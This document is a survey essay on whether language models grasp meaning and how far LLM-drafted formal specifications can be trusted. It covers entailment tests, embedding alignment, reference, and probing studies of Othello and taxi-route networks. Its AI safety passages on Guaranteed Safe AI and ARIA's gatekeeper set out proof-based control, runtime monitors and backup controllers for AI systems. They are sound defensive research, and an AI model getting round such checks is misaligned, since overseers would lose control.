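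Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Llama-2. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, it distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and it generally worked better with models that predicted text better. But the theory predicts that people avoid stating what already follows, which should make entailed sentences less likely, and the models gave them higher probabilities than other sentences. Only some narrow tests, such as those on "and" and "or", matched the theory's prediction.

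The test probably came out reversed because it assumed that speakers avoid redundancy. Merrill, Wu and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in books, news, reviews and other texts followed from the five before them. They estimate that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. Real writers repeat themselves for emphasis, like the reviewer who complains of a lemon in his beer and adds that it was not an orange. Writers also state conclusions after giving the reasons. The researchers suggest that this second habit reversed the test, though they call their account preliminary.

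So the probabilities carry information about entailment, but the known formula doesn't extract it reliably. Some of the signal may also come from words that the two sentences share, since the study's baseline controlled only for length. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also mention an erratum to the theorem. The formula can misclassify a near contradiction as an entailment, which would be a bad error in a specification.

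Even a perfect formula would supply only *entailment*, because the same probabilities fit other interpretations of the words. The formula treats each sentence as a unit, so it doesn't explain *composition*. It also doesn't recover the *intent* of a particular customer, because the theorem starts from an assumption about what speakers in general are trying to do.

### Matching representations without a dictionary

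Søgaard's argument for reference starts from the geometry of a model's vectors. The pattern of distances between its vectors for dogs, wolves and chairs may resemble the pattern in another system, such as a vision network's vectors for photographs, even though the vector for "dog" doesn't resemble a dog. Someone with two unlabeled maps of the same country could match the towns by comparing the distances between them. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries in a similar way from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples.

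Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole passage. Their system, vec2vec, was given embeddings of a million passages from one text model and of a million different passages from another. It learned to convert vectors from either model's space to the other's through a shared intermediate space. During training, a second network learned to distinguish converted vectors from genuine ones, while the converter learned to produce vectors that the second network would classify as genuine. Two further conditions kept the converter from producing vectors that looked genuine but didn't match the original passage. A vector converted to the other space and back had to end up close to where it started, and the conversion had to preserve the relations between vectors.

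In the test, the researchers converted the embedding of a new passage from one model's space to another's and checked whether the closest of 8,192 candidates there belonged to the same passage. It did in 82% to 100% of cases across twenty pairings of models. Some pairings were easy because the two spaces were already compatible, but in others the spaces had nothing obvious in common. On hospital records, which differed greatly from the training passages, the success rate was often around 10% and in one case 1%, which is still far better than guessing.

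Søgaard argues that if models learned only syntax or inferential meaning, nobody could extract a bilingual dictionary in this way. That premise is doubtful, because English and Danish speakers make mostly the same inferences about dogs, so two purely inferential networks could have similar shapes and be matched on that basis. The main vec2vec results have the same limitation, because they match text with text.

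Matches between text and images are more relevant to reference. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that as networks improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, whether they learn from words or pictures. Several papers from 2026 have weakened the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a standard measure of overall similarity rose with model size largely because bigger networks are wider and deeper. After correcting for this, it still found agreement on which items are close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) did not find the same agreement on the distances between those neighbors. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that vision and language models agree well on broad classes but less well on the order within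 a class. The ranking of models also changed when *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) corrected for unreliable measurements.

This is a problem for grounding a specification in such a match. A runway and a taxiway are close neighbors, and so are an open valve and a shut one, so a match that reliably puts valves with valves can still confuse open with shut.

Søgaard claims only what he calls weak reference, a link between words and some *representation* of the world, such as images, a database of facts or recordings of brain activity. Strong reference would link words to the world itself. Alignment can't establish strong reference because it only matches one representation to another. If the vector for "coconut" corresponds to a vision network's vector for photographs of coconuts, the word has acquired whatever connection to coconuts the vision network has, and that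 connection needs its own explanation.

One objection dates to 1928, when the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a shared structure is too easy to find, because given enough objects, one can always define relations among them that fit a given pattern. Søgaard replies that researchers can't choose the relations freely here, since a fixed formula measures the distance between vectors. This is a good answer to the charge that the matches are trivial, but it doesn't help where two items have nearly the same neighbors, because swapping them would hardly change the fit.

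Structural similarity would therefore supply some *reference*, more securely for broad kinds than for fine distinctions. It doesn't by itself determine how sentences combine or what follows from them, and it is unrelated to what a customer wants.

### Two minds and one concept

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell treat agreement between minds as the central problem of semantics. They complain that model theory, the study of truth in logicians' models, explains how a sentence's truth depends on its form but leaves out the real world. Wentworth thinks that methods for extracting meaning from text also fail, because they relate words only to other words. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, a listener who hears "the fox jumped" updates part of her picture of the world. They think a theory of meaning should identify that part and explain when another listener's picture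 contains an equivalent.

The argument starts from how quickly children learn words. An image of a million black or white dots can take 2^1,000,000 forms. A child who considered every possible way of sorting these images into "cow" and "not cow" would need about 2^1,000,000 yes-or-no answers to find the right one. Children can learn the word from a few cows, sometimes only one. So the child must already have grouped the things it sees into a fairly small number of candidate categories, and learning the word only requires picking one of them.

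To show how two minds could arrive at the same candidates, Wentworth and Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, on four measurements of each of about 150 flowers. Each run sorted the flowers into groups. A flower's group label carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing the label from one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the label from the other. Their mathematics predicts such agreement when the group explains the correlations between the measurements, the group can be identified with any one measurement missing, and both learners have the same expectations about new data.

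The last condition is a problem for language models. Both runs of the program had the same flowers, but a model trained on text predicts tokens, while a person predicts sights and sounds. Training on images narrows this gap but doesn't close it. People may also form some concepts only because human brains learn in a particular way, and a network might not form the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell's complaint about model theory resembles Jackson's point about designations, since the logician's interpretation assigns things to names without explaining how anyone recognizes them. But model theory remains the best account of *composition* and *entailment*, which the flower example isn't meant to explain. Wentworth and Lorell would add *reference* that two parties share. They leave much of *intent* aside, because their listeners take everything literally.

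### Reference through a chain of speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen look outside the network for what makes a model's words refer to things. They start from an account of names by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, in which somebody names a thing and other speakers pick up the name from one another. This chain of speakers determines what the name refers to, even for a speaker who knows almost nothing about the thing or has false beliefs about it. A model learns its words from people at the end of such chains. If the model counts as a member of their linguistic community, its words can refer to the same things as theirs.

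Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply similar reasoning to a system that estimates risk. They argue that what the system's outputs are about depends partly on the people who label the training cases "high risk" or "low risk" and on the procedure that scores the system against those labels. Søgaard notes that Cappelen and Dever don't explicitly discuss language models.

Kripke's example of an aardvark named Napoleon suggests that a borrower must intend to use a name as others do, which is a problem for this route if models lack such intentions. Millière and Buckner describe several replies. Steffen Koch argues that developers build models to reproduce past patterns of use, so a model's design can replace the intention. Jessica Pepp rejects the requirement because she thinks even mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose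 contents are meaningful because people wrote them. But they also point out that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent names for its parts that no earlier speaker has used. This matters for specifications because they are full of new terms. If a model introduces "lockout counter" and defines it in terms already in use, the new term gets its reference from those terms. If it introduces a new basic term without saying what the term refers to, there is no earlier use from which the term could inherit a reference.

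Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that a model's outputs can be meaningful whether or not the model has a mind, because they depend on a language that already exists. He uses the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who know the thing named and keep the name attached to it, and consumers, who rely on the producers. On this account, models can use names but can't be producers. That would work for a software project as long as an engineer who knows the equipment remains a producer.

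Søgaard objects that the causal chain is too weak a test of understanding. A network that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as a good model, but nobody would say that it understood the text.

For specification, the gap between referring and recognizing is more serious. A chain of use may fix what "runway" refers to. But the model could use the word correctly in every sentence and still have no way to tell whether a given plane was on the runway. "Valve shut" at Three Mile Island also had an unbroken history of use. The chain supplies *reference*, but *composition* and *entailment* depend on the network. The chain also passes on a word's conventional meaning in a community, which may differ from the *intent* of the person who wrote the requirement.

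Søgaard's sixth position combines the chain with the structural account. He suggests that a model's internal structure is the natural source of reference for words like "red", and the chain for proper names. This seems sensible, since a specification contains both kinds of term.

### What training adds to text

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human feedback can ground a model's representations, or make them about the world. Millière and Buckner explain that a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. These conditions alone don't allow for mistakes. If a frog's nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to a bee, one could say that they represent "fly or bee" and are always right. The response to the bee is a mistake only if the cells' function is to detect flies, and natural selection can explain why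 they have that function. Training also selects some of a model's internal states over others. Next-token prediction seems to select only for states that track text, but people who rate answers can prefer true ones, and so may select for states that track facts.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that feedback matters so much, because earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities without it. Søgaard instead imagines a model already so good that training on feedback changes nothing. The versions before and after training would have identical parameters, yet if reference required feedback, only the second would refer to anything, which he finds absurd. This is less absurd than it sounds, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But both versions would write the same specifications, so an engineer has no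 practical reason to care which one refers.

Images and the results of running code also go beyond text. Each of the three additions removes a premise from the skeptics' arguments but leaves a question unanswered.

| Training signal | Premise it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images with text | The model learns from linguistic form alone | Which objects a particular requirement is about |
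| Human feedback | Training rewards only the prediction of text | What this customer wants, as opposed to the raters |
| Running code | The model never learns what programs do | Inputs that nobody tried, and the world outside the computer |

Bender and Koller's argument about form alone therefore doesn't apply to the leading models, and neither does Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remark that models learn only to predict tokens. In any case, Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from a system's training objective that the system does nothing else. Searle's argument is harder to dismiss because he considered a robot that sends camera images into the room, and replied that to the man inside these would only be more symbols.

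Code execution is probably the most useful addition for formal work. In Bender and Koller's Java example, the model had read programs but never learned what they did. A model can now write a program, run it, and receive a reward when the result is correct. The program's terms stand for things inside the computer, such as numbers, lists and files, so the feedback comes from the domain itself. It can teach *composition* and *entailment* as well as *reference*, because a misplaced "not" changes the result. The 2021 theorem about hidden constants still applies, since a finite number of runs can't show how a program treats every input. Execution also doesn't settle *intent*, because a program can pass all its tests even when they don't match what the person wanted.

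Training on pictures of runways gives a model something closer to a recognition rule for "runway". This training helps with a particular plane only if the model receives a picture of that plane. Even a clear picture of the A320 would not settle whether a plane with one main gear on the ground counts as being on the runway. Someone has to decide that, based on what the reverse thrust rule is supposed to prevent.

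## The case for keeping the semantic model outside the network

If nobody has to rely on a language model knowing what its words mean, it matters less whether it does. Some researchers therefore want to put the meaning in a formal model outside the network, where people can read it and a proof checker can test what follows from it. The language model would draft this formal model and translate between it and ordinary language.

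### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme of this kind for making AI systems safe. It has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

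This is close to Zave and Jackson's D, S ⊢ R. The world model is D, and the AI system's behavior takes the place of S. The safety specification, despite its name, is R, since it concerns harm to people rather than signals at the boundary of a machine. The verifier proves that R follows from D and S.

A separate model of the world may be simpler than a network that acts skillfully in it, which is a reason to build one instead of trying to read the network. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well, though they say this could vary from one domain to another.

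They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. At the bottom there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. A neural network that simulates the world as a black box ranks one step higher. Further up are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited, though a machine may have drafted them. Language models could write the drafts as probabilistic programs, which include random choices.

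Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, so even a flawless proof can give only a weak guarantee. Human behavior is hard to predict, so the model can list everything people might do, and the proof must then cover each case.

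They also reply, correctly, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. An explicit assumption can still be false, like the one about turning wheels on the wet runway, so they recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, with a backup ready to take over. In the textbook aircraft, a monitor could have compared the wheel sensors with a measurement of height and detected that the plane was at ground level but its wheels weren't turning.

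Some terms cannot be defined formally. For these, Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications in which the overall formula is logical but a neural network determines when a concept applies, such as what counts as a pedestrian. The network would then supply the designation, so part of the meaning would be back inside a network, although the formula would at least show which part.

### ARIA's program

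The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this scheme since 2024. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a proof that it met its specification. Specially trained copies of leading AI models would draft the world models and specifications, and people would audit every change. Other copies would search for proofs, and a small, trustworthy program would check them.

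One of Dalrymple's sample specifications amounts to this:

P(someone is harmed with the AI in control who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Suppose a power grid has 10,000 equally likely futures. If the AI does nothing, blackouts injure people in 50 of them. If it takes control, it prevents all of these injuries but injures someone in two other futures. The formula counts only the two futures in which the AI causes an injury. That is over the limit, so the formula rejects a controller that would make people much safer overall. Some people would want that verdict and others wouldn't, but they can see from the formula exactly what they disagree about.

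Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, rewrote the plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she proposes a common mathematical framework for models that engineers now write in separate languages, such as differential equations for continuous motion and Markov processes for chance. A power grid, for example, combines continuous voltages, switches that are either open or closed, random demand and perhaps a neural network as controller. She calls the framework a meta-ontology, meaning a way to write and connect ontologies, which list the kinds of things in a domain and their possible relations. Her approach uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. The aim is large-scale *composition*, which would let engineers work out how a whole system behaves from the models of its parts and the way they are joined.

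Specifications in this framework would be claims in probabilistic temporal logic, which adds words like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic and attaches probabilities. A requirement on the frequency of a grid's current, f, might be:

P≥0.999 [always, for the next 60 minutes: 49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5]

This claim is true if, of all the ways the model could develop over the next hour, those in which the frequency never leaves the range have a total probability of at least 0.999. "The frequency will be in range 99.9% of the time" is a different requirement, because it would allow the frequency to be out of range for 3.6 seconds in every hour. An engineer who says "99.9% reliable" could mean either requirement.

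Ammann argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need better tools for examining these. Authoring tools would let people and AI systems move between informal wishes, formal text and diagrams. Elicitation tools would help people express requirements that they know only tacitly or that are spread across several people. Auditing tools would search for hidden assumptions and awkward cases. For example, an auditing tool might show a grid's operators the controller that prevents injuries in 50 futures and causes them in two, so that they can reconsider whether to reject it.

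In 2025, between the two plans, ARIA stopped choosing a team to train specialized AI models and put the £18 million it had set aside for that work into the tools instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he thought most of the necessary abilities would arrive anyway. Ammann also now considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

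Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. A firewall is a good place to start partly because it deals mostly with things inside computers, such as addresses and packets of data. Its designers can therefore avoid many of the problems of *reference* that a power grid or an aircraft would raise.

### A record of what the parties share

A world model describes the system's surroundings, but a customer and a machine also need to keep track of what they have agreed. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a reliable AI system needs an explicit, stable model of the common ground it shares with its user. In one example, A says "he will come" and B replies "we will set off then". "He" means Fred if Fred is the only other person in sight, and "then" means the time Fred comes, because A has just drawn attention to it. Each remark adds facts that later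 remarks depend on. Worden thinks language models have only patterns of words and can therefore switch from one common ground to another in the middle of a reply.

Suppose a customer says early in a conversation that an attempt with an expired password doesn't count as a failed login. Forty messages later, the language model writes a rule that counts it as one. If the customer's decision were stored as a fact in a formal language, a program could compare the new rule with it and report the conflict.

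Worden proposes a module between the user and the language model. It would translate what each of them writes into symbols, compare the result with its stored facts, and step in when something conflicted. He insists that engineers build it as conventional software, and to explain why, he gives the example of a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests, but the only theory of how it works is the table itself, so nobody can tell whether the next answer will be right. Engineers can prove that an ordinary calculator's method always works. Worden thinks a neural network is like the table, because a complete theory of it would be a list of billions of weights.

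This assumes that a network has no shorter description, which is doubtful because someone who studied the table might find a pattern in it. Worden's claim that a usable theory of a network is impossible is therefore too strong. But his practical advice depends only on the weaker premise that nobody can currently prove a large network will keep a fact stable.

### What a proof of correctness leaves out

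On October 5, 1960, radar at the American early-warning station in Thule, Greenland, picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officials judged an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the system's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

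The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes a program's relation to its designers' model of the world from that model's relation to the world itself. A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification, but the designers write both in terms of the same model. If they leave the moon out of that model, for example, it will be missing from both the specification and the program, and the proof will still succeed. Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness.

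A specification can also fail to express what its writer wanted. In Smith's example, the specification requires a program to take a number C and return factors A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The writer wanted 2 and 7, so adds that neither factor may be 1. The next version returns −1 and −14, which also satisfies the new specification.

Real products are harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might set the temperature, the power consumption and the price, but a cold plastic bag, or a refrigerator that threw things when someone opened the door, could meet those terms and still leave the customer unhappy. People who read contracts fill in the missing conditions from common sense, which Smith said computer programs lacked. Language models can now suggest many of these conditions because their training text includes a great deal about refrigerators,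 but they still can't make the list complete.

These omissions are dangerous. The blogger egdaylight, who connects Smith's argument with Jackson's, quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

### When a language model writes everything

In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) apply the same two distinctions to current AI. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification and so has an interest in saying that customers need expert help, but their argument doesn't depend on their authority. They point out that a language model may now write the formal model of a program, the specification and the proof. The proof checker then establishes only that the proof is valid for that model and that specification.

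The formal model may not match the code. *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+*, published by SIGOPS, gives an example from the team behind SysMoBench, a test of how well AI models describe real software. In ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, the servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. When a server changes its vote, the new vote replaces the old one. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, instead added each new vote to a set and kept the old one. A proof about this formal model could concern elections that never happen in the real program.

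The team also asked Claude to specify Etcd, a data store that uses the Raft protocol. Claude produced essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with few details specific to Etcd, as one would expect from a system that reproduces familiar text. This failure doesn't reveal a permanent limit, because the team has since built Specula, an AI agent that specializes in modeling software in TLA+, and its specifications received full marks for agreement with the code on all the current tasks.

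Even a one-line specification may differ from what somebody meant. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues, who gave a translation model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The model translated the statement into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and a contradictory premise implies anything, so Lean can prove the false statement.

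### Tying the formal model to the code

Engineers can narrow the gap between the formal model and the code by taking the language model out of the translation. They define mathematically what each construct of the programming language means and write a conventional program that uses these definitions to translate code into the formal model. To prove the translator correct, they show that it handles each construct properly and remains correct when constructs are combined. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has a proof of this kind. Engineers who find a mistake in a translation rule can fix it for all programs at once, whereas a language model's mistake may affect only one translation and take a different form in the next.

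Another way is to write proofs about the code that runs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about the machine instructions rather than a hand-written model of them. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq. People don't have to read proofs that a checker accepts, but someone still has to read the definition of "secure". Security is a favorable case because some of its rules, such as never reading past the end of a block of memory, are the same for every program.

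It takes less work to run the formal model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. If the results match on a million random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they differ on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way. That is good evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random.

SysMoBench uses a variant for programs that run continuously. It records the program's state before and after each action, then checks whether the formal model allows that step. In the ZooKeeper example, the program has only the new vote after the action but the model has both, so the check fails and shows which action is wrong. The check can't detect errors in actions that never occurred during recording. One run produced no results for a certain kind of lock because the program had never used it. The recording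 also simplifies the state, for example by keeping only the length of a log and one fact about its last entry, so the check misses some differences.

All these methods compare a program with a description of it, so none of them would have detected that the model at Thule left out the moon. To find such an omission, someone has to compare the model with the world, and Smith thought that experience of a system in real use was indispensable even when its designers had a proof.

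### The step from words to symbols

The main objection to this approach is that turning ordinary language into a formal model already requires understanding what the language means. Worden concedes that translating words into symbols is an open research problem, but his module would have to do it for every message. If a language model does the translating, any errors it makes in interpreting the text end up in the formal model.

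Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, give the objection a mathematical form. They use an index that measures, roughly, how many nested limits an algorithm needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, has an index of 1. An algorithm can run the program, answering "no" until it stops and "yes" afterward. The answer is eventually right, but one never knows whether a "no" is final. Bastounis and colleagues show that the index is infinite for resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text.

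This result rules out an algorithm that succeeds on every text, but we can't infer from it how often a translator will fail on ordinary requirements. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is secure, yet Claude proved security properties of 123 libraries. A translator that is unsure can also ask the writer, as with Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling.

Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish proving a theorem from checking a particular proof of it, two tasks that people often confuse. If someone has translated the theorem's statement faithfully, any proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, even if it is unrelated to the original proof. Checking the original proof is harder because the translation must also preserve the meaning of every step. An engineer usually needs only some proof that the system meets its requirement, so the main risk in specification is mistranslating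 the statements and definitions, which are generally much shorter than the proofs.

Supporters of the approach can accept that a language model will make mistakes in translation, but they argue that a formal model makes those mistakes visible. An error about what "failed login" means is hidden in a network's weights, whereas in a formal model it is a line that people can read and whose consequences software can work out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. If a customer wants to "lock the account after three failed logins", one such case might be three failures on three different days, each from a different device and each followed by a successful login. Only the rule "three ever" would lock the account. The customer can say whether it should be locked in that case without being able to read logic.

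The approach thus leaves *reference* and *intent* largely to people, who don't always notice the errors they can see. The mistake about 3ˣ = 5 was in a single symbol, ℕ, for the natural numbers. Software might catch that mistake by testing whether the premises can all be true together, but that test wouldn't catch the wrong rule for locking accounts, because the rule is consistent.

How accurately the language model interprets the requirements therefore still matters. Suppose a specification has 500 statements and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. If the language model gets 2% of the statements wrong, two errors remain, and if it gets 20% wrong, twenty remain. The reviewers may also depend on AI to choose the cases they look at. A model that omitted expired passwords from the rule for failed logins may also omit them from the cases it selects for review. Ammann lists how far people can rely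 on such systems among the program's open questions.

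## Whether trained networks contain models of the situations they describe

How often a language model misreads a requirement may depend on whether it tracks the situation a text describes. Someone reading a log of a lift's movements can say at any point which floor the car is on. A network might also compute the floor, or it might only follow patterns in which words come next. Researchers can look for the difference directly because they can inspect every number inside a network. The clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on games, robot programs, taxi routes and orbits, where researchers know the true state at every step.

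### Reading a state and changing it

At each token, every layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its activations. To find out whether these contain, for example, the position in a board game, researchers run the network on many games and save the activations after each move, along with the true state of each square. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a square's state from the activations, and test it on new games. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe adds an intermediate step, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

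A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, but it doesn't prove that the network has a model of the board. If the activations held only a list of the moves, a powerful probe could learn the rules from its own training and work out the board itself. The network may also not use the information, just as the tree in Titus's example doesn't use its rings.

To check the first doubt, researchers commonly train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights and compare the results. The second doubt calls for an intervention, in which they alter the activations so that the probe reads a different state, let the network finish its computation, and compare the output with what would be right in that state. If they turn one white disc black and the network then predicts the moves that are legal with a black disc there, its predictions depend on the activations they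 changed.

### The Othello board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can therefore change color many times after a player places it.

"Emergent World Representations" describes an eight-layer network trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, such as "E6", with no mention of colors, rules or a board. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01% of cases, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made errors in only 0.02% of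 cases.

Nonlinear probes misread 1.7% of squares in the best layer, compared with about 26% in a network with random weights. The researchers then changed one square at a time by adjusting the activations in several successive layers, so that later layers wouldn't restore the original board. They counted each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it predicted as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, while its original predictions would have averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average was 0.06. The training games could not have contained such boards, so remembered sequences of moves can't easily explain this result.

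Linear probes trained to identify discs as black or white had misread at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no single weighted sum can convert ownership into colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right about 99.6% of squares. The researchers could also change a disc's owner by adding one vector to the activations in each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a representation.

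Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything it does. In the second half of a game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the board representation in these late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly. The network apparently computes the board and also uses shortcuts.

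Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including Mistral and Llama-2, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the Othello board.

### Programs for a robot

Unlike Othello, programs have sentences whose meaning depends on how their parts combine. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on 500,000 short programs for a robot that moves around a grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the five grids that the program produced from them, but never the grids in between. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained network wrote a program that turned each starting grid into the right final one 92.4% of the time.

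As the network wrote each command, the researchers used probes to read from its activations the direction the robot would be facing at that point, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. To separate what the network had computed from what the probe had learned, they gave the commands new meanings. One version swapped "turn left" and "turn right", and the other changed the meaning of every command, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move". They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the real ones.

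| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Every command changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Nonlinear, smaller | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Nonlinear, larger | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The probes did worse with the new meanings, so the activations contain some information about what the commands really do. But the largest probe still reached 76% with meanings the network had never encountered, so most of its 82% isn't evidence about the network. Swapping left and right is a weaker test because it mostly mirrors the robot's path, and a probe could convert one path into the other.

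This supports *composition*, because where the robot ends up depends on the order of the commands. It also bears on Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests, which they limited to a learner equipped to recognize them. Nobody equipped this network to recognize its examples, and it learned only by predicting the next token. However, Jin and Rinard never altered the activations to see whether the program changed. They infer that the network uses these states because, in the second half of training, it wrote more correct programs as the probes became more accurate.

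### Valid turns on an impossible map

Another kind of test uses only a network's outputs, not its activations, and checks whether they are consistent with any state at all. Suppose a system locks an account after three failed logins in a row. One user fails twice, while another fails, succeeds, and then fails twice. Their histories differ, but both accounts now have a count of two, so what can happen next is the same for both. If one more failure locks only one of them, the system isn't following the rule.

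Accounts in different states must also differ in what can eventually happen to them, though the difference may not show up right away. An account with no failures and an account with one both stay unlocked after the next failure, but a second further failure locks the account that started with one. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two states of a finite-state system really differ, some sequence of events is possible from one but not from the other.

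*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why checking that a network's next step is legal isn't enough to establish that the network models the situation. In one example, players drop discs into the seven columns of a board with 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

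The researchers then trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east". One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random routes. For the same-state test, they took two routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations. A perfect score is 1. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other valid ones.

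| Training routes | Valid next turns | Intersections read by a probe | Same-state score | Valid trips when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time when there were no detours. A probe could usually recover the taxi's location, yet the network treated two routes to the same place as different situations. The score for this is strict because a turn counts as allowed if its probability is above 1%, so a small difference in probability after two routes can count as a disagreement. The results with detours are better evidence of a practical problem because they don't depend on that threshold.

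The researchers also drew the map implied by the third network's routes, using real streets wherever possible. The map had streets labeled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the strange streets.

The taxi study is consistent with the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Li's networks, and the one trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did badly and failed immediately when the researchers forced it to make unexpected moves. Expert games and shortest routes include few of the possible situations, so a network trained on them gets little practice with the rest.

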